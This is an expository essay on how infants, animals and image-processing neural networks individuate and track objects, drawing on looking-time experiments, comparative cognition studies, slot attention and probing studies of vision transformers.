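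The second example doesn't depend on how many objects people can track. A woman watches a silent foam ball, painted to look like steel, roll down a table while a real steel ball rolls behind a curtain. Her perceptual system assigns the sound to the foam ball. Barkasi and Openshaw argue that her perceptual system has opened a single object file, which can represent at most one of the balls, yet she sees one ball and hears the other. They answer the objection that she hears only a sound by arguing that the sound gives her information about the steel ball, such as how quickly it is speeding up, just as the sound would if she could see that ball.

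Even if Barkasi and Openshaw are right, experiencing an object isn't enough for tasks that depend on its identity. Sally could see every item on her desk and still not know which of two identical pencils was which, just as the waiter couldn't tell which cup was which after a colleague shuffled them.

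## What infants and animals show

Ten-month-old babies can't tell us which of two identical pencils is which, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. Babies tend to look longer at what they didn't expect. Many psychologists have concluded that babies pick out individual objects before they can talk, as Burge believes. Others think babies start with features alone, as Quine suspected.

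### A duck, a ball and one screen

Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants’ Metaphysics*, tested whether babies can tell from the appearance of two toys that there are two of them. A typical trial goes like this:

1. The experimenter lowers a screen onto an empty stage, with two toys out of sight behind it.
2. A yellow duck comes out on the left and goes back behind the screen.
3. A white ball comes out on the right and goes back. The baby never sees both toys at once.
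4. After each toy has come out several times, the experimenter moves the screen aside. Sometimes both toys are there, and sometimes there is only one, because she has quietly taken the other away.
5. An observer who can't see the stage times how long the baby looks, stopping when the baby has looked away for two seconds.

An adult who sees a toy duck come out and then a ball expects two toys, because one toy doesn't turn into another. A baby who also expects two should look longer than usual when there is only one. But babies often prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one, so Xu and Carey also measured how long babies looked when no toys had come out beforehand. In their last experiment, 16 babies aged ten months and 16 aged twelve months saw familiar things, such as a ball and a bottle.

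| Age | Before the screen moved | Looking at one toy | Looking at two toys | Babies who looked longer at two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | No toys came out | 6.6 s | 9.1 s | 12 of 16 |
| 10 months | Two toys came out in turn | 6.9 s | 10.7 s | 13 of 16 |
| 12 months | No toys came out | 8.1 s | 11.5 s | 12 of 16 |
| 12 months | Two toys came out in turn | 8.7 s | 7.7 s | 4 of 16 |

The ten-month-olds preferred two toys, and watching the toys come out made no clear difference to that preference. The twelve-month-olds lost the preference after watching the toys come out, which suggests that they expected two toys and found a single one odd.

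Ten-month-olds were better at working out that there were two toys when they could use the toys' locations. In an earlier experiment, some babies briefly saw both toys at once, one on each side of the screen, before the toys began appearing one at a time. Of these babies, 5 of 16 then looked longer at two toys than at one, compared with 15 of 16 babies who had not seen the toys together. In another experiment, identical toys came out from the outer edges of two separate screens, and nothing crossed the gap between the screens. One toy could not have appeared on both sides without crossing the gap, and the babies looked longer when there was only one toy (9.3 seconds) than when there were two (7.5 seconds).

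To check whether the ten-month-olds had noticed that a duck is different from a ball, Xu and Carey left each toy in view until the baby looked away. Babies who saw a duck every time soon lost interest, while babies who saw a duck and a ball by turns did not. They had noticed the difference but didn't use it to work out that there were two toys. Babies, like machines, can therefore register features without using them to individuate objects.

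### The case for objects first

Philosophers use the word "sortal" for a concept, such as "cup" or "dog", that determines what counts as one thing of that kind and whether a thing seen later is the same one. Xu and Carey suggest that young babies have only one very general sortal, roughly "bounded thing that moves along an unbroken path". They call this the Object-first Hypothesis. On this view, babies acquire more specific sortals, such as "duck" and "ball", towards the end of their first year.

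It makes some sense for infants to rely on place and motion before kind, because the same rules about place and motion apply to all solid objects, while the changes an object can survive depend on its kind. A plant that has doubled in size since the spring may well be the same plant, but a chair twice the size of yesterday's is a different chair. A baby who doesn't yet know these differences is better off relying on location.

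Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, used a different measure and found the same change between ten and twelve months. Babies watched toys go in and out of a box and then reached inside. When they had seen two toys at once, both age groups kept feeling around for the second. When they had seen two different toys one at a time, only the twelve-month-olds did. The twelve-month-olds stopped searching once they had found the missing toy, so they were not just reaching out of excitement.

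The change comes at about the age when babies begin to understand nouns. According to their parents, 9 of 23 ten-month-olds in Xu and Carey's experiments understood none of the words for the four familiar objects, while 11 of 13 twelve-month-olds understood at least two. Xu later found that nine-month-olds succeeded if the experimenter named each toy as it came out. In another study, twelve-month-olds watched an adult look twice into a box whose contents they couldn't see. They searched the box longer if she had used two different new words than if she had used the same word twice.

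Other psychologists think Xu and Carey's task makes babies look less able than they are. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, point out that the baby has to compare two separate events, one with a screen and one without, which they call event mapping. Monitoring a single event for inconsistencies may be easier, and babies succeed at 9.5 months or earlier on simpler tasks of this kind. In one task, a large ball goes behind a screen too narrow to hide two balls, and a small ball comes out.

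However, a baby who looks longer at the small ball may think that one ball has shrunk, or may just be reacting to the new size, without concluding that there are two balls. Káldy and Leslie (2005) raise the second possibility about older experiments in which an experimenter secretly swapped a hidden toy. Xu and Carey's method avoids this problem because it tests how many objects the baby expects.

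It's also unclear whether twelve-month-olds succeed by recognising kinds. They succeed when the objects differ in both shape and kind, such as a cup and a bottle, but fail when the objects differ in colour or size, or are two differently shaped cups. They may be recognising a cup and a bottle as different kinds, or they may just need a big enough difference, since things of different kinds usually also differ in more of their features (Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy, 2013).

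### The case for features first

Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel argue in *Coming from a world without objects* (2020) that babies don't individuate objects at all. On their view, a baby registers features and learns which patterns of them tend to follow which. If a cat leaves the room and returns, the baby registers more cat, much as Quine's infant registers more mama.

The experiment with two screens seems to challenge this view because the toys looked alike. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, reply that the scene as a whole still contained useful features. A stage with two screens has more visible edges than a stage with one, and two ducks side by side make a different pattern from one duck. A baby might have learned that a certain sequence of patterns usually leads to a two-duck pattern, without representing either duck as an individual. They argue that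 any difference in number that a baby can perceive comes with some difference in features.

They support this with neural networks that predict the next frame of a video without any built-in records of objects. They claim only that features could be enough in principle, not that babies work like these networks. But a network without built-in object records may still learn something like them during training.

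The two sides also disagree about why babies sometimes fail to keep track of how many objects there are. When a small blue ball comes out from behind a screen and goes back, and then a larger red ball does the same, babies of twelve months or younger seem to form no expectation about how many balls are there. In 2019 Maayan Stavans and colleagues explained this with two systems in the baby's mind. One keeps object files and, at this age, sorts things only into broad categories, so it registers one ball. The other reasons about physical events and uses the difference in size, so it registers two. When these counts differ, the baby forms no expectation about the number.

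*Why Not Just Features?* replies that the physical-reasoning system could be enough on its own. Stavans and colleagues had grouped the experiments into six types, and this system correctly predicts what babies expect in five of them. The exception is the type with the balls, which the object-file system also gets wrong. But the second system was meant to explain exactly this case, since babies fail where physical reasoning alone would have them succeed.

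Hildebrandt and her co-authors offer a different explanation for the failure, which is that babies may not yet have learned which changes to expect when things go behind a screen. This explanation would be more convincing if babies who knew that size mattered in such events also used it to tell two objects apart. Lin and colleagues (2024) report that babies notice when a tall object goes behind a screen and a short one comes out, and that they look for a tall object behind a tall screen. Yet twelve-month-olds who see two objects of different sizes, one at a time, do not conclude that there are two.

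### Does a baby need the concept of identity?

The features-first view also rests on a philosophical argument, which Hildebrandt and colleagues adapt from Gareth Evans and Ernst Tugendhat. They argue that a child needs a concept of identity to individuate objects, because she has to treat an object as the same as one thing and distinct from another. That concept needs criteria, which for physical objects come from space and time. Two cups may look alike, but they can't be in the same place at the same time. The child therefore needs a framework of places that doesn't depend on how things look.

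Hildebrandt and colleagues think children acquire this framework by learning pairs of words such as "here" and "there" or "this" and "that". When a girl holds up a cup and calls it "this", her father across the room calls it "that". The cup's colour and shape don't explain the change of word. To use the words properly, she has to grasp that both refer to the same thing from two positions, and that this thing can't be a feature. Children say "this" and "that" very early, but don't master how the words replace each other until somewhere between the ages of three and seven.

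Butterfill (2022), in *Do Infants Represent Objects?*, gives three replies to the premise that individuating objects requires a concept of identity. One is that the premise would exclude too many children. In a study by Josef Perner and colleagues, three-year-olds understood that a key could open both a snake's cage and a lion's cage, but they had great difficulty understanding that the key that opens the snake's cage is the same key that opens the lion's. If representing objects requires a concept of identity, it seems that even these children can't represent a key.

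Hildebrandt and colleagues might accept this, since they think children master "this" and "that" late. But they also say a child can have the concept implicitly, by behaving according to its rules without representing them. Three-year-olds surely meet that lower standard in everyday life, and ten-month-olds seem to meet part of it when they look longer at a single duck that would have had to cross a gap unseen.

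Butterfill offers another account of what representing an object could be. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that babies' perception follows certain principles, for example that objects hold together and don't affect each other at a distance. If a baby's visual indexes work according to these principles, then the principles describe how the world would have to be for her perceptual system never to go wrong. Butterfill suggests that this is one thing we can mean when we say the system represents objects. The system can work this way without a concept of identity, just as a chess program can use a castling flag without a concept of a rook.

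Finally, he replies that nobody has given a general reason to think that representing something requires a concept of it. Burge would agree. A defender of the premise could answer that objects are a special case, because identity is part of what it means to be an object. But the defender would then have to explain why the system must represent this fact about objects, rather than just track individual objects correctly.

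Butterfill raises a further difficulty about what would count as a test. *Why Not Just Features?* asks for an experiment that nobody could pass by processing features alone. If every perceptible difference in number comes with a difference in features, no such experiment is possible, except perhaps with features that nobody can perceive. The same problem would arise for adults. Their responses also depend on the light and sound that reach them, so someone determined to explain those responses by patterns of features could always find one.

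One approach is to look for errors that only one kind of system would make. A ten-month-old who sees that a duck and a ball are different, but counts them as two objects only when they are in separate locations, is behaving as the Object-first Hypothesis predicts. A features-first theorist has to explain why the infant uses the difference in location but ignores the difference in appearance. If the explanation is learning, animals with almost no experience should not succeed at such tasks.

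### Apes, monkeys and newly hatched chicks

Researchers who compare species often divide knowledge of objects into four parts: continuity, cohesion, solidity and identity. Continuity means that an object goes on existing out of sight and moves along an unbroken path. Many mammals and birds can find food they saw someone hide. Great apes can do so after 30 seconds, though they make more mistakes than without the wait. There is much less evidence that animals can find food that moves while it is out of sight, and the best results come from great apes and some birds.

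Cohesion means that an object holds together. Twelve-month-old babies usually choose the larger of two crackers when an experimenter puts them in separate cups, but not if she has first broken the larger one into pieces. Babies and great apes seem to know that the pieces still exist, but seem to lose track of how much cracker there is.

Solidity means that one object can't pass through another. Apes choosing between two small boards prefer the one tilted as though food were underneath. Rhesus monkeys look longer when an apple seems to have fallen through a solid shelf. But when the monkeys search for a fallen apple themselves, they look below the shelf instead of on top of it.

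The fourth part, identity, covers how many objects there are and which is which. In *Ape metaphysics*, Mendes, Rakoczy and Call (2008) gave 14 chimpanzees, five bonobos and four gorillas a version of the box task. Each ape saw the experimenter put one or two grapes into a box, but the experimenter secretly placed the second grape on a false ceiling. After finding one grape, the ape had another 20 seconds to reach in. The apes reached in again significantly more often if they had seen two grapes.

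In a second experiment with 24 apes, the experimenter put one piece of food into the box, and the ape found either that food or a different kind. The apes reached in again more often when the food was different, as if they expected the first piece to still be inside. This counts against the suggestion that a creature needs nouns to individuate objects by their properties or kind. Kersken, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Capuchin monkeys individuate objects based on spatio-temporal and property/kind information*, report similar abilities in capuchins.

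An ape that expects banana and keeps searching after finding carrot might just be looking for something yellow. Webb Phillips and Laurie Santos tried to rule this out with rhesus monkeys. An experimenter appeared to take a white piece from inside a coconut and put it in a box, where the monkey found either coconut or a similar-looking piece of apple. The monkeys searched longer after finding apple, so they were not relying on appearance alone. However, the researchers counted searching around the box as well as inside it, and didn't check whether the monkeys would stop once they had found the missing piece. Mendes and colleagues added that check and counted only reaches into the box.

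In 2011 Laura Fontanari and colleagues tested three-day-old chicks. One object went behind a screen, came out and went back. At a second screen, one object went behind and a different one came out and went back, so at least two objects had to be there. Chicks tend to approach the larger group, and these chicks preferred the second screen. In another study, newly hatched chicks looked for a familiar object behind screens that could hide it, rather than behind screens that were too small or lay too flat.

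A three-day-old chick has had little time to learn which patterns follow which, so these results favour a built-in way of keeping objects apart. They also make the failure of ten-month-old babies more puzzling. Either chicks have an ability that humans develop later, or the two tests don't measure the same thing. A chick could also choose the second screen because it saw two different sets of features disappear there, without representing two objects.

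Even taken at face value, these results are all evidence of individuation, not of re-identification among look-alikes. An ape that has seen two grapes go into a box expects to find two, but it would have no reason to mind if the experimenter swapped both for exact duplicates, unlike a child whose favourite blanket had been replaced. To test whether animals keep track of a particular individual, researchers need a task in which animals do worse if they choose a look-alike instead.

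### A frog and an ant

Some animals do well without representing stable object identity. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found fibres in the frog's optic nerve that responded strongly when a small dark spot moved through part of the frog's view, but not when the whole scene moved. A frog will snap at almost anything small that moves like an insect, and can starve among dead flies that lie still.

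If one fly passes behind a leaf and another comes out, a frog can snap at the second just as it would have at the first. By the equivalence test, it doesn't need to record which fly is which. A frog that swallows a pellet instead of a fly has mistaken one kind of thing for another, and tracking individuals better would not have helped.

The ant's task is stricter, because a desert ant that has been looking for food has to return to one particular nest. It does this largely by path integration, which means adding up the distance and direction of each stretch it has walked. If stretch $i$ has length $\ell_i$ and direction $\theta_i$, the way home is

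$$H = -\sum_i \ell_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i).$$

An ant that walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north can return to its starting point by walking 50 metres in a straight line, which takes it 30 metres west and 40 metres south. It can work out this path from two stored numbers, without remembering the route it took.

If an experimenter picks the ant up at this point and puts it down 20 metres to the east, it runs 50 metres in the usual direction and searches 20 metres east of the nest. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues glued stilts to the legs of ants that had just walked ten metres to some food. The ants took about as many steps home as they had taken on the way out, but the steps were longer, so they went about five metres too far.

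The ant is heading for a place. This brings it back to its own nest because the nest stays put, no other nest takes its place, and nobody normally carries the ant about. (Desert ants use landmarks and smells too, especially near the nest, which helps when the sum is slightly off.)

### Parents that need to know their own chicks

Parent birds provide a natural test of when an animal can rely on location instead of recognising individuals. A gull that feeds another pair's chick wastes food that could have gone to its own, so how much it needs to recognise its chicks depends on whether they can get mixed up with others.

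The kittiwake is a gull that nests on narrow cliff ledges, where a chick that wandered off would fall. In *Adaptations in the Kittiwake to Cliff-Nesting* (1957), Esther Cullen reported that kittiwakes accept strange chicks placed in their nests for weeks after their own have hatched. The chicks of ground-nesting gulls soon walk about, and their parents learn to recognize them within days and often attack strange chicks. But herring gulls, which mostly nest on the ground, sometimes adopt strange chicks.

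In the terms used for Pengi, a kittiwake can act on a role, "the chick in my nest". If another chick replaced its own, the parent should respond differently, but on a cliff such swaps hardly ever happen outside experiments. A parent that treats the two chicks alike can be fooled, like Cantwell Smith's computer with the swapped USB stick, but it loses almost nothing.

Kittiwakes differ from other gulls in many ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the difference arises because of whether chicks wander. Michael Beecher and colleagues found a similar contrast in swallows. Bank swallows dig their burrows close together, sometimes by the hundred, and young from different burrows mix once they can fly. Rough-winged swallows usually nest alone. Bank swallows rejected strange chicks that were about old enough to leave the burrow, while rough-winged swallows accepted them.

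Bank swallow parents accept other birds' chicks while their own are too young to leave the burrow, and become selective shortly before the young begin to fly. This is better evidence than the comparison between species, because the same parents change their behaviour when location stops being a reliable guide to which chicks are theirs.

### Identity or a signature?

Bank swallows recognise their young by calls that become distinctive at about the time the chicks are ready to leave the nest. Parents also respond to recordings of those calls, so they are responding to a signature, much as a phone with face unlock does.

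How good a signature has to be depends on how many chicks are around. Suppose that calls come in $K$ distinguishable versions, all equally common, and that $n$ other chicks are nearby. The chance that at least one of them has the same version as a given chick is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n.$$

With 100 other chicks and 25 versions, the chance that at least one of them shares a given chick's version is about 98%. With 400 versions, it falls to about 22%. A parent with only one other brood nearby could manage with far fewer versions, and one whose chicks never leave the nest might need none.

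Beecher and colleagues compared cliff swallows, which nest in large colonies, with barn swallows, which usually nest alone or in small groups. Calls differ more from chick to chick in cliff swallows than in barn swallows. These differences make it easier for parents to recognize their chicks, just as a sticker on a cup makes it easier for a player to follow that cup in the shell game.

A parent bird can reject other birds' chicks without being able to tell its own apart. It only has to sort chicks into "mine" and "not mine", as people tracking identical crosses sort them into targets and distractors. Feeding its chicks fairly might require more, but a parent can often do this by feeding whichever one begs hardest.

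The chick's identity still matters because, as with the ewe and her lamb, feeding a stranger with the same signature would be an error by the biological standard. The parent succeeds only if it feeds its own chick, but it uses a signature, a location or both to decide which chick to feed. It needs to distinguish individuals only finely enough to keep such errors rare.

### When a test hides an ability

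A kittiwake that feeds another bird's chick may be unable to tell it from its own, or may notice a difference and feed it anyway. Cullen's observation doesn't show which. A parent with nothing to gain from rejecting chicks might never act on a difference it perceives, so researchers would need a different test, such as rewarding the bird for telling two chicks apart.

A dog's failure on a test can be misleading. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early tests in which an experimenter put a treat in a movable container, carried the container to a hiding place, left the treat there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects.

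Later research suggested that the container was distracting them. In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues found that dogs did worse with such a container even when they could see the treat being moved. Other tests now suggest that dogs know hidden objects continue to exist. Their failures therefore no longer show that they lose track of an object as soon as it disappears. Working out where an unseen treat has gone is a harder task, and these findings don't prove that dogs can do it.

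The same caution applies to successes. In one study, cockatoos found food after experimenters rotated the platform holding the containers. The experimenters had used magnets to move the food, and some birds can sense magnetic fields, so the cockatoos may not have needed to follow anything by eye.

Voudouris and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI. Language models can get sums with large numbers wrong partly because they receive the digits in awkward groups, and grouping the digits from right to left makes some models much more accurate. A model that loses track of a cup in a video may likewise have missed a swap because it received too few frames. A researcher should show it the same shuffle with more frames, or describe the swaps in words, before concluding that it can't track individual objects.

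## Grouping in image models

Researchers can look for an ability in an artificial network's internal activity as well as in its behaviour. Many have looked for grouping, often called object binding, in networks that process still images. For years, a common view was that a network could not group features into objects unless engineers built in a special mechanism for doing so.

### The case for built-in machinery

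Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued for this view in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. They started from the many-properties problem, which is that a record of the colours and shapes in a scene doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. Clark had tried to solve this problem by attaching features to places.

Greff and colleagues traced the problem to how information moves through a network. Training fixes the weights, which largely determine which units affect which others, but the correct grouping of features changes with every picture. They thought this was why networks cope badly with new arrangements of familiar things. For example, agents trained on the video game *Breakout* failed when someone moved the paddle slightly.

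Greff and colleagues concluded that networks don't learn to handle separate, symbol-like entities "simply as a byproduct of learning". Lopes would add a second system with symbols, but Greff and colleagues wanted to stay within neural networks and build in mechanisms that encourage a network to form representations of objects.

### Slot attention

The best-known mechanism of this kind comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It divides a picture among a few vectors called slots, which they compare to object files because any slot can hold any object. It works as follows:

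1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a list of feature vectors, one for each small region, and adds information about where each region is.
2. Each slot starts with random numbers drawn from the same distribution.
3. The mechanism scores how well each region matches each slot, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one for each region.
4. Each slot takes an average of the regions' features, weighted by its shares.
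5. A small network combines this average with the slot's previous contents.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, usually for three rounds in total.

If $M_{ij}$ is the score of region $i$ with slot $j$, the slot's share of that region is

$$\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}.$$

If two slots have scores of 2 and 0 for a region, the first gets 88% of the region and the second gets 12%. The slots compete because one can gain share only if another loses it. Once a slot has taken in part of a cup, the rest of the cup tends to match that slot better in the next round.

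During training, each slot produces its own picture and a mask showing where that picture applies. The network combines these into one image, and training reduces the difference between that image and the original. Training uses no labels showing which pixels make up an object.

On artificial scenes with up to six simple solids, the network's grouping of pixels scored 98.8% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. A version with ordinary layers in place of slot attention scored 60.4%.

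A slot's number doesn't identify an object. All slots follow the same rule, so two that started with the same values would stay identical through every round. Random starting values make the slots differ, and if the network processes the same picture again, Anna's cup may end up in a different slot.

### Grouping in networks without slots

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for grouping in networks that have no slots. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and gives each patch an embedding. In every layer, attention lets each patch take in information from the others, in amounts that depend on the picture. This removes part of the obstacle Greff and colleagues described, because information no longer flows the same way for every picture.

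Li and colleagues trained a probe to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. For patches with embeddings $x$ and $y$, it computes

$$\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices that pick out part of each embedding, $b$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

The probe multiplies the two embeddings because adding them would not be enough to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose a network marks every patch of one car with $+1$ and every patch of another with $-1$. The product of two marks is $+1$ if the patches belong to the same car and $-1$ if they don't. The sum is $2$ or $-2$ for the same car and $0$ for different cars, so no single cut-off on the sum separates the two cases. Probes that could only add did much worse. Linear probes similarly failed to find black and white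 discs in the Othello network.

The probe learned from photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the best layer of each network.

| Network | How it was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "different" | | 72.6% |
| DINOv2-Large | To give matching outputs for different views of a picture | 90.2% |
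| Supervised transformer | To predict people's labels for pictures | 84.2% |
| CLIP | To match pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | To fill in hidden parts of a picture | 76.3% |

The probe on DINOv2 used more than the kind of thing each patch showed. It did better than a probe that first sorted each patch into a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes. It also did better than one that first assigned each patch to a particular object. The information seems to lie in how pairs of patches relate, with no separate label for each object.

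### Shuffling the signal

Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2-Large uses this information. At layer 18 of 24, they took the part of each embedding that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the image's patches, then retrained simple readouts for two tasks. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel by kind, so two cars can share one region, while instance segmentation must outline each car separately. The scores measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

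| Measure | Intact | Half shuffled | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance segmentation | 35.14% | 31.39% | 28.19% |
| Semantic segmentation | 44.14% | 41.03% | 39.20% |
| Training loss (lower is better) | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 |

Full shuffling lowered the instance segmentation score by about a fifth and the semantic segmentation score by about a ninth. The drop was larger for the task that requires separating objects, as expected if the shuffled information is about grouping. Giving the patches of each object their true shared signal raised the instance segmentation score to 37.02%. The rise in the loss suggests that training rewarded the network for encoding grouping, although Li and colleagues computed only the main part of the loss.

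They say they have not established a causal relationship between grouping and performance on these tasks. Their method assumes that the probe separates the grouping signal from everything else in the embedding. If it doesn't, the shuffling also moves some information about colour and texture to the wrong patches, which would harm any kind of segmentation. Harding raises the same objection to ablation. A useful control would be to shuffle an equally large part of the embedding that is unrelated to grouping and measure how much performance drops.

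### Two identical cars

Li and colleagues also made a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe linked patches that looked alike. In the middle layers, it linked patches within each car but not between the identical cars. In the later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. In a simpler picture with two identical cars and a boat, many pairs of patches from different cars scored close to 1 by the last layer.

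The network can distinguish the two cars only by location. Li and colleagues prove that attention gives the same output for two patches with the same content if the network receives no information about their positions. Position also became harder to read from the embeddings in the later layers, and the error increased markedly at layer 21.

They suggest that the network uses position to work out which patches belong together, and drops it once it is no longer useful. On this account, the network keeps the cars apart only to collect the features of one without mixing in the other's, which helps it produce a good description of what is in the picture. That description would not have to change if two identical cars shared it, so by the equivalence test the network could merge them without loss. Merging them would lose information that a system needs if it has to outline each car or say which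 one is on the left.

Later work suggests that the network preserves more of the distinction than this. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) examined attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute attention separately. For each patch, it averaged the positions from which a head draws information and called the result the patch's address. When the researchers pasted exact copies of a zebra onto a background, the patches of each copy had their own address. The addresses still distinguished the copies at layer 10 of 12 in smaller versions of DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3.

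The same study supports part of Li and colleagues' account too. Grouping patches by the computation that sets their addresses scored 0.615 out of a perfect 1. Grouping them by their final-layer features scored only 0.289, because those features tend to merge objects of the same kind. Within an attention head, the information about where to look distinguished one zebra from another, while the information passed along mostly indicated that both were zebras. So the network may still use the distinction between individual objects to direct its attention in late layers, while putting little of it into its final output.

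Editing the address computation in one head redirected its attention to a different individual. This is evidence that the head uses the information, though a head can use information that no task depends on.

### Links that weaken with distance

A probe can score well on average and still miss most of an object. Two patches picked at random from one object are often close together, so a probe that links nearby patches will often be right. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answers change with distance. For two patches of the same object that are $d$ patches apart, the probability that the probe links them roughly follows

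$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

Here $a$ is the size of the part that fades with distance, $\lambda$ is the distance over which that part shrinks to 37% of its size, and $c$ is the level that remains. For DINOv3 on one collection of photographs, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The average probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

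The probe correctly linked 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more. The distance between patches explains most of this difference, since the probe performed similarly on objects of different sizes when the patches were equally far apart.

A probe like this can link a bus's front wheel to its door, and the door to its back wheel, without linking the two wheels. The links, like face matches, are not transitive, so they are only evidence that two patches belong to the same object. A program could fix this by treating any chain of linked patches as a single object, but then one mistaken link between two parked buses would merge them into one object.

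Some of the links seem to be built up locally. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained probes on pictures of two identical blobs. The probes did worse when the researchers scrambled the outlines by rotating each patch in place, which kept the colours and positions the same. Some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, responded strongly when an outline continued from one patch to the next. Disabling the five strongest of these heads often weakened grouping more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones. The probes still did far better than chance on the scrambled blobs, so continuous outlines are only one of the cues.

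Singal also found that the probe confused patches from two different objects more often when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was 12 to 13 percentage points, and it remained when he compared pairs at equal distances or objects of equal sizes. Simple similarity between embeddings gave a gap of only about 5 or 6 points.

This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the network merges cars, but the depth at which the gap peaks does not. If the later layers merge objects by class, the gap should have been largest at the end. In DINOv2-Large, it was 6.7 points about a quarter of the way through the network, 13.5 halfway, 6.8 at three quarters and 4.0 at the end.

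The two results may be compatible. The gap is a difference between two accuracies, so it can shrink because the probe gets worse at separating objects of different classes. Two cars in a street photograph also usually differ in colour or angle, unlike the exact copies in the test picture. Singal, the sole author of this preprint, studied only four layers of each network and calls the results on depth preliminary. But Li and colleagues based their account of identical objects on a few constructed pictures, so it is too early to say that networks generally discard the distinction between individuals.

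### The masked autoencoder

Engineers train a masked autoencoder by hiding a large share of a picture's patches and having the network rebuild them. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the first part of the network, the encoder, processes only the visible patches, and a second part fills in the rest. Engineers then usually keep the encoder and fine-tune it, training it further on the task they care about.

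The probe's 76.3% accuracy on this network is only 3.7 points above always answering "different", and slightly below the 77.16% that Li and colleagues got from a single cut-off on the distance between patches. Singal found scores of 0.54 for a masked autoencoder and 0.85 for CLIP, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Yet masked autoencoders are useful. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced them in 2021 and reported 87.8% accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard image classification test with a thousand categories. They perform worse without fine-tuning. According to *Which Direction to Choose?* (2025), their features are worse than DINO's for semantic segmentation, though in some respects the gap is smaller than people might expect.

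The training task helps explain the weak signal. A network can often fill in a missing piece of a red bus from the red around it, without representing where the bus begins and ends. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) found that networks trained to fill in hidden patches use some of their capacity to encode patch location, because location makes a patch easier to predict. Such a network has much of the information about what is where that grouping requires, but it may not combine that information into objects.

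The masked autoencoder has the same general design as the other networks but lacks a strong grouping signal, so the design alone doesn't guarantee one. Its features are still valuable for later tasks, which shows that a network can learn useful features without making it easy to read from them which patches belong together.

The masked autoencoder is a weaker counterexample to the claim that some tasks require grouping. Masked autoencoders do well at detecting objects after fine-tuning, and a detector has to put separate boxes around two identical cars. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fine-tuned network may have acquired a grouping signal that the original lacked. Running Li and colleagues' probe before and after fine-tuning would help settle whether this happens.

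The original network may also contain more than the probe finds. *Objects as Addresses* tested a masked autoencoder among its eight networks and found heads in the last layers that distinguished objects of the same kind. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) reports that masked autoencoders learn to cluster patches by pattern, although clustering by pattern alone would put two zebras in one cluster.

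### What a still picture can't test

When a network separates two identical cars in one picture, it groups the patches belonging to each car but does not re-identify either car. If the cars swapped places exactly, the picture would be identical pixel for pixel, so the network would produce the same activity.

The same applies to the copied zebras. When the researchers moved one copy, the patches in its new location got a new, nearby address, while the other copy's address barely changed. But the network processed each picture with no record of the earlier one. If the copies had traded places, nothing in the network would have changed, and each address would have stayed with its location instead of following its zebra.

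Li and colleagues sometimes write that the network encodes "object identity", which is reasonable for a single moment, since two patches either belong to the same object or don't. But a household robot could group patches perfectly and still bring Anna the wrong cup. Researchers need at least two moments to test identity over time, and some video models carry slots from one frame to the next.

### Whether grouping still needs slots

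Li and colleagues suggest that better training could strengthen grouping in ordinary transformers without slots. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that segmentation models, which outline everything in a picture, have largely achieved what slots were meant to achieve.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared slot-based networks with two segmentation models on artificial scenes containing 11 to 23 realistic objects. The segmentation models had not trained on these scenes. One of them, HQES, scored 87.2% for assigning pixels to the right objects, while the best slot-based networks scored 71.1%. On a stricter measure of how well the outlines fit, HQES scored 63.8% and the best slot-based networks scored 29.9%.

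An outline doesn't describe what is inside it, so they added a second step. They cut out each object, put it on a grey background and passed it through an ordinary image network. This gives each object its own embedding, much as slots do. They tested whether this helps when the background is misleading, as when a land bird appears over water. On Waterbirds, a test of this kind, accuracy for the hardest group of pictures rose from 83.6% without cutting out to 92.1% with outlines from a slot-based network and 96.0% with outlines from HQES.

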